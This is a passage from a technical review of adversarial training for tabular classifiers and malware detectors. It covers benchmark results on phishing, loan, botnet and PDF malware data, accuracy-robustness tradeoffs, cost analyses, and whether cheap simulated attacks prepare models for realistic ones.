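Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robust accuracy in all cases, but in their own results STG's robust accuracy fell by more than 40 points on the loan data. On the intensive care data it fell to 45.2%. Two of their tables give different starting values for that drop, 50.3% and 63.8%. The higher one is probably right, because Djilani and colleagues later measured 63.6% for the same network.

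The malware networks had little to gain from adversarial training because their robust accuracy was already between 93% and 97% with ordinary training. Simonetto and colleagues consider these models completely robust, but the high accuracy may be due more to the attacker's limited budget than to the networks. Many of the features record which software libraries a program imports. If the dataset stores each import as 0 or 1, adding one import moves the row by a distance of 1, twice what the attacker is allowed.

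### Adding synthetic rows

The benchmark also tests whether adding synthetic rows improves the result. Each batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, and adversarial training attacked half of the real rows and half of the synthetic ones. Five of the six sources of synthetic rows were generative models. The sixth, Cutmix, mixes half of the features of two real rows of the same class.

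On the loan data, adding synthetic rows helped some models that were still vulnerable after adversarial training. With adversarial training alone, VIME had a robust accuracy of 10.4%. This rose to 66.1% when Simonetto and colleagues added rows from TVAE, a model that compresses real rows and generates new ones from the compressed form. VIME's overall accuracy fell from 65.1% to 62.8%. Adding TVAE rows also raised STG's robust accuracy from 12.1% to 67.8%.

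The best source of synthetic rows depends on the task and the network. TVAE rows lowered VIME's robust accuracy on phishing from 69.8% to 63.6%. Rows from GOGGLE, which models the dependencies between features as a graph, raised RLN's robust accuracy on phishing from 56.2% to 66.1% but lowered it on the loans from 63.0% to 32.0%. Cutmix, the simplest method, was best in 7 of the 20 combinations of task and network, and adversarial training without synthetic rows was best in 4.

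Augmentation sometimes worked without adversarial training. TabNet trained with Cutmix alone still detected 89.3% of phishing links under attack, with an overall accuracy of 86.0%. This was a better balance of robustness and accuracy than TabNet achieved with adversarial training alone, though the Cutmix model still blocked about 24% of legitimate links.

Some of the benchmark's conclusions about augmentation are unreliable because it mainly uses recall to measure clean performance. Simonetto and colleagues name the generator CTGAN as the best augmentation for clean performance in every task. But on botnet traffic, VIME trained with CTGAN rows flags every row, so its recall and robust accuracy are both 100% while its precision is 0.7%, the share of botnet rows in the data. A 2024 snapshot of the public leaderboard has the same flaw. When it is sorted by robust accuracy, the top STG entry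 for botnets misclassifies 56% of all rows, yet ranks above an STG with nearly perfect precision.

This also affects their finding that clean and robust performance are correlated after adversarial training. On the loans, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. But both measure the share of the same class that the network flags, so networks that flag more rows score higher on both. The correlation therefore does not show that networks can become more robust without making results worse for honest borrowers.

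Simonetto and colleagues tried to explain why training with one generator, WGAN, collapsed on the loan data. They compared WGAN's rows with those of two generators that had caused no such problem, and trained a classifier to separate WGAN's rows from those of one of the two, but neither test explained the collapse. Their detailed results suggest that the problem was the network, because all the collapses on the loan data involved TabNet, which also failed there after adversarial training on real rows alone.

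### Stronger attacks and later measurements

Simonetto and colleagues tested whether the gains would hold against a stronger attacker by giving CAA up to ten times as many gradient steps and search generations, and by letting it change inputs by a distance of up to 5. On phishing, the best networks that combined adversarial training with synthetic rows withstood the longer attacks. At a distance of 5, TabNet with both defences caught more than 40% of attacked links, while TabNet with adversarial training alone caught none.

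With features scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 5 is large enough for the attacker to move 25 of the 63 features from one end of their range to the other. A phishing link altered that much could have the same features as a legitimate one, so a network that still flags it may also be flagging many legitimate links.

In 2025, Djilani and colleagues ran CAA again on the hardened networks for phishing, loans and intensive care. Robust accuracy on phishing was 52.9% for TabTransformer, 67.8% for VIME and 91.8% for TabNet, all within four points of the original results. They also hardened foundation models by changing the context. One of these, TabICL, reached a robust accuracy of 75.6% on phishing, while its overall accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 95.7%. The hardened TabICL blocks about 5.8% of legitimate links, almost the same as a TabTransformer with no defence. It is more accurate and harder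 to evade than the hardened TabTransformer, RLN and VIME.

Niewzwaag and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy. They trained a transformer on a different selection of Lending Club loans, with altered applications making up 20% of the training data. When they altered the applications with FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, accuracy on unaltered loans rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, but recall on defaults fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. In their test set of about 62,600 loans, the adversarially trained network wrongly refuses roughly 2,300 fewer good borrowers but misses roughly 900 more defaults. It is therefore worse for a lender if a missed default costs more than about 2.5 times as much as a refused good borrower.

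The same experiment exaggerates the gain under attack. The hardened network caught 94.4% of defaults when the applications had been altered with FGSM, compared with 68.4% when they were unaltered. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the network learns to recognize the fixed-size shift that the attack introduces. An applicant who will default can leave the application unaltered, so recall against an attacker who chooses freely cannot exceed 68.4%. The ordinary network caught 65.6% of defaults under FGSM. The hardened network can therefore improve on that figure by less than three points, and may not improve on it at all.

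### Why accuracy can fall

One explanation is that adversarial training takes weight away from features that predict well but are easy to change. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where this is unavoidable. In it, one strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot change it enough to matter. There are also many weak features, each slightly higher on average for one class than the other.

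Suppose there are 900 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.1 for fraud and −0.1 for legitimate payments. A single feature barely separates the two classes. The mean of all 900 has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so classifying by its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If the attacker can shift each feature by 0.2, the averages of the two classes swap and the same method is right only 0.1% of the time.

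Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Choosing the robust classifier therefore lowers clean accuracy by four points, however much data the defender has.

A second explanation is a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that form overlapping clouds of points. In this model, a single labelled example can be enough to classify unaltered points well, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Ignoring constants, robustness would require about 8 times as many examples for the 63 phishing features and about 156 times as many for the 24,222 malware features.

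Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that a shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy, even if every altered row has the correct label and a perfect model exists. Fitting the altered rows also changes the model's predictions elsewhere, and where real rows are scarce, there is too little data to correct any errors this introduces. The problem disappears with enough data. They propose using an ordinary model to label many unlabelled examples, then training robustly on these together with the labelled ones.

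The third explanation is that the budget allows changes large enough to move a sample across the real boundary between the classes. If a thief can turn a fraudulent payment into a copy of a legitimate one, no classifier can block every version of the fraud and still accept the legitimate payment. A smaller budget may avoid this conflict.

Robustness need not reduce accuracy when classes are well separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove that if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r. They found that the separation in common image datasets is much larger than the usual attack budgets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in L∞ distance, while the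 usual budget is 0.031. They concluded that the accuracy lost on images comes from the training methods rather than the data.

The condition is easier to meet when only one class attacks. If legitimate customers do not alter their payments, the gap between the classes only has to exceed the thief's budget, rather than twice that budget. Rows that differ in an immutable feature cannot conflict, because no attack can make them identical.

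### What the tabular results can distinguish

With tabular data, a defender can test the first explanation directly by removing every feature an attacker can change, as Kireev and colleagues did, and measuring the remaining accuracy. The accuracy lost this way is an upper limit on how much a robust classifier has to lose. On TwitterBot the loss was only 0.2 points, so any larger loss would come from poor training. On HomeCredit it was 12.4 points, and a robust classifier may have to give up some of that.

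The phishing results show that the training matters as well. All five networks learned from the same links and faced the same attack budget, so the overlap between the classes was identical. Yet STG and TabNet reached about the same robust accuracy with overall accuracies of 86.2% and 70.0%, so the data cannot explain TabNet's additional loss. The hardened TabICL combined an overall accuracy of 95.7% with a robust accuracy of 75.6%, at least against CAA, so that level of robustness is possible on this data without a lower overall accuracy.

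The loan data support the same conclusion. TabTransformer gained 62 points of robust accuracy while its AUC fell by only 0.006, so most of its original vulnerability was not needed to rank unaltered loans well. The small drop is surprising because an AUC of about 0.72 shows that borrowers who default and borrowers who repay often look alike, which should make it harder to gain robustness without losing clean performance.

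It is harder to tell whether more data would reduce the losses. The loan dataset has more than 100 times as many rows as the phishing dataset and fewer features, but TabTransformer's AUC fell by almost the same amount on both (0.006 and 0.007). This is only weak evidence against a shortage of data as the main cause, because the tasks differ in many other ways. A better test would adversarially train the same network on a tenth, a third and all of the loan data.

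Tests with synthetic rows don't show whether more real data would reduce the loss of accuracy, because a generator learns only from the original rows. On the phishing dataset, all six kinds of synthetic rows lowered the overall accuracy of the adversarially trained TabTransformer. Real unlabelled rows, which Raghunathan and colleagues used, could work better, and a mail filter processes plenty of them.

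A defender can also look for overlap without training a model. For each malicious row, a program searches for a legitimate row that the attacker could imitate within the perturbation set. For each match, the classifier must either block the legitimate row or let an attack through. Simonetto and colleagues do not report the number of matches, so readers cannot tell which losses come from overlap and which come from too little data.

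### When hardening pays

Whether the protection justifies blocking 22 more links per 1,000 depends on how common phishing is, how often phishers adapt their links and how much harm each kind of error does. The following illustration uses the benchmark's error rates for TabTransformer on phishing, but its results are not from the benchmark.

| | Ordinary | Hardened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
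| Unaltered phishing caught | 93.7% | 94.1% | +0.4 points |
| Attacked phishing caught | 8.9% | 56.7% | +47.8 points |
| Legitimate links blocked | 5.7% | 7.9% | +2.2 points |

Let π be the share of links that are phishing, a the share of phishing links that have been altered to evade the filter, and m the cost of a missed phishing link divided by the cost of a false alarm. The hardened network catches an additional 0.004 of the phishing links if none are attacked and 0.478 if all are, so it is the cheaper choice when

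π × (0.004 + 0.474a) × m > (1 − π) × 0.022

If half of all links are phishing and both errors are equally harmful, π and 1 − π cancel out and m equals 1. The condition then holds once a exceeds 0.018 ÷ 0.474, or about 4%, so hardening is worthwhile on the benchmark's balanced data even if very few phishers attack.

Real traffic rarely contains equal numbers of phishing and legitimate links. Suppose a filter checks 100,000 links, of which 1,000 are phishing links, all altered to evade detection. The ordinary network catches 89 of them and blocks about 5,640 legitimate links. The hardened network catches 567 and blocks about 7,820. It stops 478 more phishing links but raises about 2,180 more false alarms, so hardening is worthwhile only if a missed phishing link does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

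The required cost ratio rises quickly as phishing and attacks become rarer:

| Share of links that are phishing | All phishing attacked | Half attacked | A tenth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 9.0 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 46 | 91 | 428 |

The networks with the highest robust accuracy do worse in this calculation. With balanced classes and equal costs, hardening STG is worthwhile only if more than about 37% of phishing links are attacked, and for TabNet the threshold is about 66%. If 1% of links are phishing and all of those are attacked, the cost ratio has to exceed 39 for STG and 67 for TabNet, but only about 3 for TabICL.

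The cost of a false alarm depends on how the bank handles flagged transactions. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024) describes a system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas that quarantines suspicious transactions for employees to inspect. There, a false alarm takes a few minutes of work and delays the customer. Suppose an inspection costs 5 euros and a missed fraud costs 100. If the bank's classifier had TabTransformer's error rates and 1% of transactions were fraudulent, adversarial training would save the bank money once about 22% of the fraudsters adapted their transactions to evade detection. It would also add more than 2,000 inspections per 100,000 transactions, which the bank might not have the staff for.

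The bank could avoid some of these inspections by raising the hardened network's threshold. The benchmark gives robust accuracy at only one threshold per network, so the bank would have to measure on its own data how a higher threshold affects robust accuracy.

The share of fraudsters who adapt is harder to estimate, because a successful evasion looks like an ordinary transaction in the bank's records. The share can also change after deployment, as fraudsters learn which attempts get through. The calculation also assumes that fraudsters evade the classifier as well as CAA does, with full access to the network and thousands of trial rows. Against weaker attackers, the ordinary network would catch more than 8.9% of the altered rows, so hardening would add less.

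## Whether simulated attacks prepare a model for real ones

A defender can train a model on edited rows or on altered real objects. Editing rows is fast but often produces rows that no real object could produce, while altering a real object can take minutes. Training on these impossible rows would save a lot of work if it also protected the model against attacks that can actually occur.

In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a model on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute, protects it against realistic (realizable) ones. They ran the tests in botnet detection, malware detection and text classification.

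### What realistic attacks cost

The table shows how long each attack took to produce one example in the two tabular tasks, and how long 1,500 examples would take at that rate.

| Task | Attack | Realistic | One example | 1,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnets | PGD | no | 0.12 s | 3 minutes |
| Botnets | FENCE | yes | 0.95 s | 24 minutes |
| Malware | PGD | no | 0.002 s | 3 seconds |
| Malware | MOEVA | no | 36 s | 15 hours |
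| Malware | AIMED | yes | 45.3 s | 19 hours |

AIMED is slow because it alters real Windows programs and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. Android attacks can take even longer. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) report that realistic attacks take more than 200 seconds per app. They reduced this to about a second by calculating in advance how each possible change to an app affects its features, then combining those effects in feature space. Even so, training a neural network this way could take 15 hours per epoch.

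Someone also has to design the attack. PGD comes with standard software libraries, while MOEVA needs an expert to write down the rules that relate features to one another. For an attack on real objects, Pierazzi and colleagues require changes that the attacker can make and that preserve what the object does, look plausible and survive preprocessing. An attack can fail the last condition even if the malware still works. For example, Grosse and colleagues added entries to an Android app's manifest, but Bostani and colleagues note that a defender may be able to remove such entries before classifying the app.

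### Botnets: impossible attacks that helped

For botnet detection, Dyrmishi and colleagues used traffic from the Neris, Rbot and Virut botnets. They adversarially trained one neural network with PGD and another with FENCE. The budget was an L2 distance of 12. All of the rows FENCE produced obeyed the rules between features, but none of the PGD rows did. They then attacked every network with FENCE, using 100 iterations instead of the five used in training.

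| Botnet | Training | AUC, no attack | Robust accuracy against FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | ordinary | 0.975 | 0% |
| Neris | PGD | 0.973 | 100% |
| Neris | FENCE | 0.966 | 100% |
| Rbot | ordinary | 0.635 | 84.9% |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.635 | 100% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 0.596 | 100% |
| Virut | ordinary | 0.800 | 70.8% |
| Virut | PGD | 0.788 | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 0.719 | 100% |

PGD training protected the networks as well as FENCE training did, and it lowered the AUC less on all three botnets. The paper's text gives some slightly different robust accuracies, such as 99.7%, but the conclusion is the same.

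The smaller drop in AUC with PGD may have little to do with realism. Dyrmishi and colleagues used a variant of PGD designed to preserve clean accuracy, which stops changing a row as soon as it evades the network. FENCE moved the Neris and Virut rows about four times as far. Training on a FENCE attack with smaller steps might have lowered AUC no more than training on PGD did.

Neris is the most convincing of the three cases. The Rbot detector performed poorly even before hardening, with an AUC of 0.635. The Virut test set has about 5,000 rows, and if 0.74% of them are botnet traffic, as in the dataset's description, the 100% is based on about 37 rows. FENCE is also a feature-space attack. Its rows are consistent enough for someone to build matching traffic, but the experiment did not send any.

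### Malware: cheap attacks that did not help

The malware detector was a random forest, trained on the same Windows files and 24,222 features as the malware task in *Tabular Bench*. A forest has no useful gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network with the same AUC and ran PGD on the network. They also used MOEVA, with and without enforcing the rules that relate features to each other. For each attack, they altered 1,500 malware files or their feature rows, added the results to the training data and retrained the forest.

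| Attack used for retraining | Altered rows that obey the rules | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MOEVA without rules | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MOEVA with rules | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Only retraining on examples from AIMED clearly helped, and it prevented about 80% of the evasions that had succeeded against the original forest. The test used roughly 1,070 malware files, so the gain from retraining on PGD examples was about six files and could easily be chance.

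The MOEVA result shows that adding rules to simulated attacks may not make them useful for training. Every row from the version with rules obeyed all of them, yet the retrained forest was no harder to evade. The rules covered properties such as the total number of imported functions. A row can satisfy them all and still correspond to no working program, or to a program very different from the ones AIMED produces. MOEVA also took almost as long as AIMED, so a defender would have spent most of the time needed for realistic attacks without making the model harder to evade.

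Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no noticeable difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that if unrealistic examples do not help on a small scale, no amount of computation will make them help.

### Direction, size and shared features

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference between the two tasks by comparing how the attacks move rows. Let a be the change that a realistic attack makes to a row and b the change that a cheap attack makes to the same row. Cosine similarity compares their directions:

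cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum, over all features, of the product of the two attacks' changes, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if the attacks move the row in the same direction, 0 if the directions are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a realistic attack lowers a payment's scaled amount by 0.4 and raises the scaled account age by 0.3. A low-compute attack that changes them by −0.04 and +0.03 has a cosine similarity of 1 with the realistic attack, although its changes are a tenth the size. If the low-compute attack only raises the account age, the similarity is 0.6.

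Their measure of size, called aggressiveness, divides the distance the attack moves a row by the distance to the nearest real row that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) ÷ D(x, xₙₙ)

Here, x̂ is the altered row and xₙₙ is that nearest real row. If the nearest legitimate payment is at a distance of 1, the realistic attack in the example has an aggressiveness of 0.5 and the smaller one has 0.05.

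The table compares these measures with the results of training. It includes two text datasets, in which the low-compute attack misspells words and the realistic one replaces them with synonyms. The last three columns give accuracy against the realistic attack.

| Dataset | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | No hardening | Cheap hardening | Realistic hardening |
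|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |
| Malware, MOEVA with rules | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 76.3% | 75.8% | 95.2% |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |

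In the attacks on botnet detectors, PGD and FENCE also both changed the same feature the most. This was feature 591, which records the bytes sent on port 443, the port that normally carries encrypted web traffic. PGD changed every feature it was allowed to change, mostly by similar small amounts, whereas FENCE changed only two substantially. Training against PGD taught the network not to rely on feature 591, so it also prepared the network for FENCE.

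In the malware data, the attacks changed different sets of features. PGD altered nearly all of them, while MOEVA altered only a group that describes how often each byte value occurs. AIMED changed some of that group and many features that record which functions a program imports. It altered 266 features in every file.

### Whether three tasks support a rule

This explanation is plausible, but the text results do not fit it well. The film reviews have about the same cosine similarity as Neris, and the two attacks are much closer in size than on Neris, but unrealistic hardening achieved less than a third of the gain from realistic hardening on the reviews and about a quarter on the tweets. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to coverage, which can differ even when two attacks point the same way on average. Synonym attacks on positive reviews produced examples that were 72% more spread out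 than the misspellings, so the misspellings missed many vulnerable areas.

AIMED's average of 42.26 on malware is also less informative than it looks. The paper reports a standard deviation of zero for AIMED and 629 for MOEVA, whose average is 0.02, so the two entries are probably swapped. If so, a few files with enormous changes dominate AIMED's average, and a median would describe the typical attack better.

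A bigger problem is that the botnet and malware experiments differ in almost everything. The botnet detector was a neural network hardened with fresh attacks throughout training, and both attacks on it used its gradients. The malware detector was a forest that was retrained once, on rows that PGD had generated against a different model. PGD also changed those rows very little, because raising its budget above 0.1 did not make the changes any larger. The model type, the hardening method or the weakness of the attack could explain why PGD failed.

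Attack strength can matter even when both attacks satisfy the data's constraints. For example, a context built with CAPGD gave TabPFNv2 almost no protection against CAA. A fairer test of realism would be to harden one copy of a model with attacks that take little compute and another with realistic attacks of equal strength, then vary the direction of the changes, their size and the features they alter, one at a time.

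### Later results on malware

Bostani and colleagues came closer to testing whether simulated attacks prepare a model for real ones. They trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors, including neural networks, linear models and decision trees, on two sets of yes-or-no features. One set has 10,000 features, most of them zero in any given app, and the other has 379. The attacks that needed little computation were PGD and JSMA, which changes the features with the most influence on the output. The realistic attacks were PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the model, and EvadeDroid, which works without it.

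The table shows how much robustness the neural networks gained through training, beyond what the undefended model already had. The budget is the number of features an attack may change.

| Features | Budget | Tested against | Trained on PGD | Trained on JSMA | Trained on a realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | PK-Greedy | 32.6% | 59.3% | 63.6% (PK-Greedy) |
| 10,000 | 50 | EvadeDroid | 27.6% | 48.4% | 0.3% (PK-Greedy) |
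| 10,000 | 80 | PK-Greedy | 26.4% | 36.3% | 0.0% (EvadeDroid) |
| 10,000 | 80 | EvadeDroid | 29.6% | 50.9% | 17.7% (EvadeDroid) |
| 379 | 90 | PK-Greedy | 45.7% | 47.8% | 63.2% (PK-Greedy) |
| 379 | 90 | EvadeDroid | 57.6% | 61.0% | 31.0% (PK-Greedy) |
| 379 | 50 | PK-Greedy | 47.4% | 51.2% | 86.0% (EvadeDroid) |
| 379 | 50 | EvadeDroid | 59.4% | 65.4% | 84.8% (EvadeDroid) |

With 10,000 features, training on JSMA gave useful protection against both realistic attacks, while training on EvadeDroid gave little protection even against EvadeDroid itself. With 379 features, training on EvadeDroid worked best by a wide margin. Training on realistic examples was therefore not necessary for protection and did not guarantee it.

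The main advantage of realistic examples was preserving performance on unaltered apps, which mattered little for the neural networks but a lot for simpler models. On the 10,000 features, PGD training lowered a linear model's F1 from 86.1% to 72.6%, while PK-Greedy training lowered it only to 85.1%. Bostani and colleagues suggest that training on impossible rows makes the model give up real distinctions to defend against inputs no attacker can produce. They report a similar trade-off in an earlier paper by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, where training on unrealistic attacks provided reasonable robustness but considerably worsened performance on unaltered files.

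Bostani and colleagues also found that neural networks often became more robust when a larger share of the malware in training consisted of altered examples that took little computation to make. Quantity can therefore matter, though this is compatible with the narrower claim that adding more examples is useless if the first ones did nothing. In their plots of selected models, when training on one attack protected against another, the two attacks had often changed the same features, which supports the role of shared features.

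Individual results from the experiment warrant some caution, because a small change in the settings can evidently move them by tens of points. When Bostani and colleagues trained a decision tree with PGD at budgets of 50, 55 and 60, its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy was 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2%, respectively.

The 2026 evidence favours Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware result. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) hardened a detector that turns Windows programs into images. PGD evaded the undefended detector every time, and MalGuise, a realistic attack that alters program files, evaded it 13% of the time. The best PGD training cut PGD's success rate to 3.2% but gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Training on MalGuise cut that attack's success rate to about 5% but left the detector completely vulnerable to PGD. PGD changes every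 pixel a little, while MalGuise changes a few places in the image, which fits the explanation based on direction and shared features. Both later experiments used malware, so neither tests whether the botnet result holds for other traffic, payments or loans.

### Making realistic training affordable

Li and colleagues also found that realistic training can be fast. Their detector learns from a large set of older files and 500 recent ones. Running MalGuise on only the recent malware took about half an hour with 30 parallel processes and brought the total training time to 0.76 hours, compared with 0.71 to 1.08 hours for the PGD versions. Attacking the older malware as well added almost 18 hours and lowered MalGuise's success rate only from about 5% to 3%. The share of unaltered malware that the detector caught also fell by 32 to 44 percentage points.

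Another approach is to learn how to attack instead of searching from scratch for every example. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own attempts, to choose among changes that could be made to a working program. They attacked a commercial antivirus model that analyzes reports of what a program does when it runs. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%, but this result covers only the changes on their list. They recommend training on the full range of feasible changes, and possibly only on those, because hardening a model against one kind of change can weaken it against others. *REPLICANT* (2026) also learns policies for altering malware and uses them to harden detectors.

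### A pilot test before paying for realistic attacks

Since the results vary so much between tasks, a defender can run a small test before deciding:

1. Choose about 200 malicious objects that the current model catches and that are not in its training data. Run the realistic attack on them.
2. Run the cheap attack on the rows of the same objects. Compare the median cosine similarity, the median aggressiveness and the features that each attack changes most.
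3. Harden a copy of the model with the cheap attack, and set its threshold so that it flags the same share of legitimate rows as the original.
4. Run the realistic attack again, this time against the hardened copy. Count only the objects that both models caught before the attack.

Step 4 matters most, because the text results show that similar directions and sizes do not guarantee protection. It needs a fresh attack, since the evasions from step 1 targeted the old model. Bostani and colleagues' measure of relative robustness is a convenient way to score the result. If Rᵥ is the robust accuracy of the original model and Rₕ that of the hardened one, both in per cent, then

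relative gain = (Rₕ − Rᵥ) ÷ (100 − Rᵥ)

On Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware data, this is 2.4% for PGD and 80% for AIMED. At AIMED's speed, attacking two models with 200 objects takes about five hours, compared with 77 hours to attack every malware file in the training set once. With 200 objects, a difference as large as 76% versus 95% would be clear, but a gain of a few points could be chance.

If the relative gain is high, the defender can use the low-compute attack for most of the training. If it is low, the defender may find a remedy in step 2, such as a larger budget or freezing the features that the realistic attack never touches. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose, as future work, a similar way of steering low-compute attacks towards realistic examples. If a second attempt also fails, the defender could start with realistic attacks on a small set of recent objects, as Li and colleagues'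 results suggest.

The gap between attacks that take little compute and realistic ones is probably smaller in some fields than in others. Rajhans and Khawarev point out that phishers directly control most of the features that describe a link's structure, whereas many network features depend on one another. A bank could create realistic attacks by having testers try to get a set of purchases past a copy of its fraud filter.

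A defender without testers or a realistic attack can test the hardened model on past evasions that were discovered later. The original model missed all of these by definition, so almost any new model will seem to improve on it. The defender should therefore also train an ordinary model with a different random seed and count how many of the evasions it catches. Only what the hardened model catches beyond that number is evidence that the hardening worked.

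## Whether protection against one attack family extends to others

The defender assumed that the thief could change the amount of a payment but not the age of the account, so adversarial training selected the linear fraud filter Model B, which puts more weight on account newness, over Model A. If the thief instead buys an older account, which lowers newness by 0.25, Model A still blocks the payment with a score of 0.15, but Model B's score falls to −0.1 and the payment goes through.

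An attack can differ from those used in training by making a change that the perturbation set did not include, such as buying an aged account. It can also make only changes from that set but find them with a different search method. Most of the evidence on both cases comes from malware detectors, and it suggests that protection carries over to a new search method much more easily than to new changes.

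### Four detectors of malicious PDF files

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) hardened PDF malware detectors with a real attack or with edited feature vectors, then tested them against attacks not used in training. All the detectors were support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the training examples.

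SL2013 and Hidost use the structure of a PDF file as input. Each feature records whether the file contains a particular path through its tree of objects, such as /OpenAction/JS, which leads to a script that runs when somebody opens the file. SL2013 has 6,087 of these features, and Hidost merges similar paths to get 961. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata, such as the file size and the number of times a keyword occurs. PDFRate-R uses 135 numerical features, and PDFRate-B records only whether each of them is zero.

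The real attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It selects the most promising variants to modify further, for up to 20 generations, and runs them in a sandbox to check that they are still malicious. The feature-space attack adjusts one randomly chosen feature at a time to minimize the detector's score plus a penalty for distance from the original row, and repeats the search from several random starting points.

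Tong and colleagues retrained repeatedly with both attacks, stopping when the attack found nothing new or after a fixed number of rounds. Retraining SL2013 with EvadeML took ten rounds, and the first few made little difference. The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files each detector still caught when EvadeML attacked it.

| Detector | No hardening | Trained on EvadeML | Trained on feature-space attack | Same, with conserved features frozen |
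|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 96 | 100 | not defined |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

If EvadeML were the only threat, training on its attacks would be the safest choice for SL2013, and training on unrestricted feature-space attacks would leave both structural detectors fairly easy to evade.

### Features that the malware needs

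The last column of the table uses conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malicious function. For example, an attacker can delete the script from a malicious PDF, but the file may then do no harm. An attacker cannot change immutable features at all.

To find conserved features, a program deletes each object from a malicious file in turn and runs the result in the sandbox. If the file is no longer malicious, the program instead replaces the object with one from a harmless file. The corresponding feature is conserved for that file if both changes break the malware. Since files differ, the program drops a feature from the common list if the files that work without it outnumber those that need it by at least three to one. This left eight features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. The method works only with yes-or-no features, so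 Tong and colleagues did not apply it to PDFRate-R.

Ordinary feature selection would not have found the eight conserved features. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear model to use only eight of SL2013's features, just three of those were conserved. The model had to use 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. A path such as /Pages can be essential to a malicious file and still be common in harmless ones, so its presence does little to distinguish them.

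Freezing these eight features during the feature-space attack raised SL2013's detections under EvadeML from 62 to 87 and improved performance on unaltered files. This is probably in part because, without the restriction, the attack can remove every trace of the script from a row that is still labelled "malicious". Training on such rows pushes the detector to flag harmless files that have no script.

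The choice of which features to freeze can matter a lot. When Tong and colleagues froze only the four Hidost features that involve JavaScript, the detector caught 53 of the 100 files, compared with all 100 when they froze the full list. On SL2013, freezing only the JavaScript features worked better than freezing the full list, and the detector caught all 100 files.

Tong and colleagues suggest that a web link or an attachment could be a conserved feature of spam. In payment fraud, one might be a delivery address that the thief can reach. A bank cannot confirm this in a sandbox, so its investigators would have to judge which features a fraud requires.

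### Attacks that neither method had used

Tong and colleagues then ran five more attacks, and the training methods ranked differently. MalGAN got every file past most of the detectors trained on EvadeML, but all three detectors with binary features that were trained in feature space with conserved features still caught every file.

Mimicry+ makes a malicious file resemble the harmless files that the detector scores as most benign. Most of the files it modified evaded the version of PDFRate-R trained with EvadeML, but the version trained in feature space remained robust. Mimicry, an older form of the attack, had little success against either version.

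Tong and colleagues wrote another attack that exploits a flaw in the software that computes PDFRate's features. The attack rewrites names such as /JavaScript in an equivalent encoding that the software fails to decode. The PDFRate-R trained on EvadeML attacks caught 30% of these files, compared with 100% for the version trained in feature space.

These results contradict the general claim that adversarial training protects only against the attack used in training. The claim can fail when a new attack searches among changes that the training attack could already make. MalGAN, for example, only adds features, and the feature-space attack can add almost any feature. Training on EvadeML, by contrast, covered only the variants that EvadeML's own search produced.

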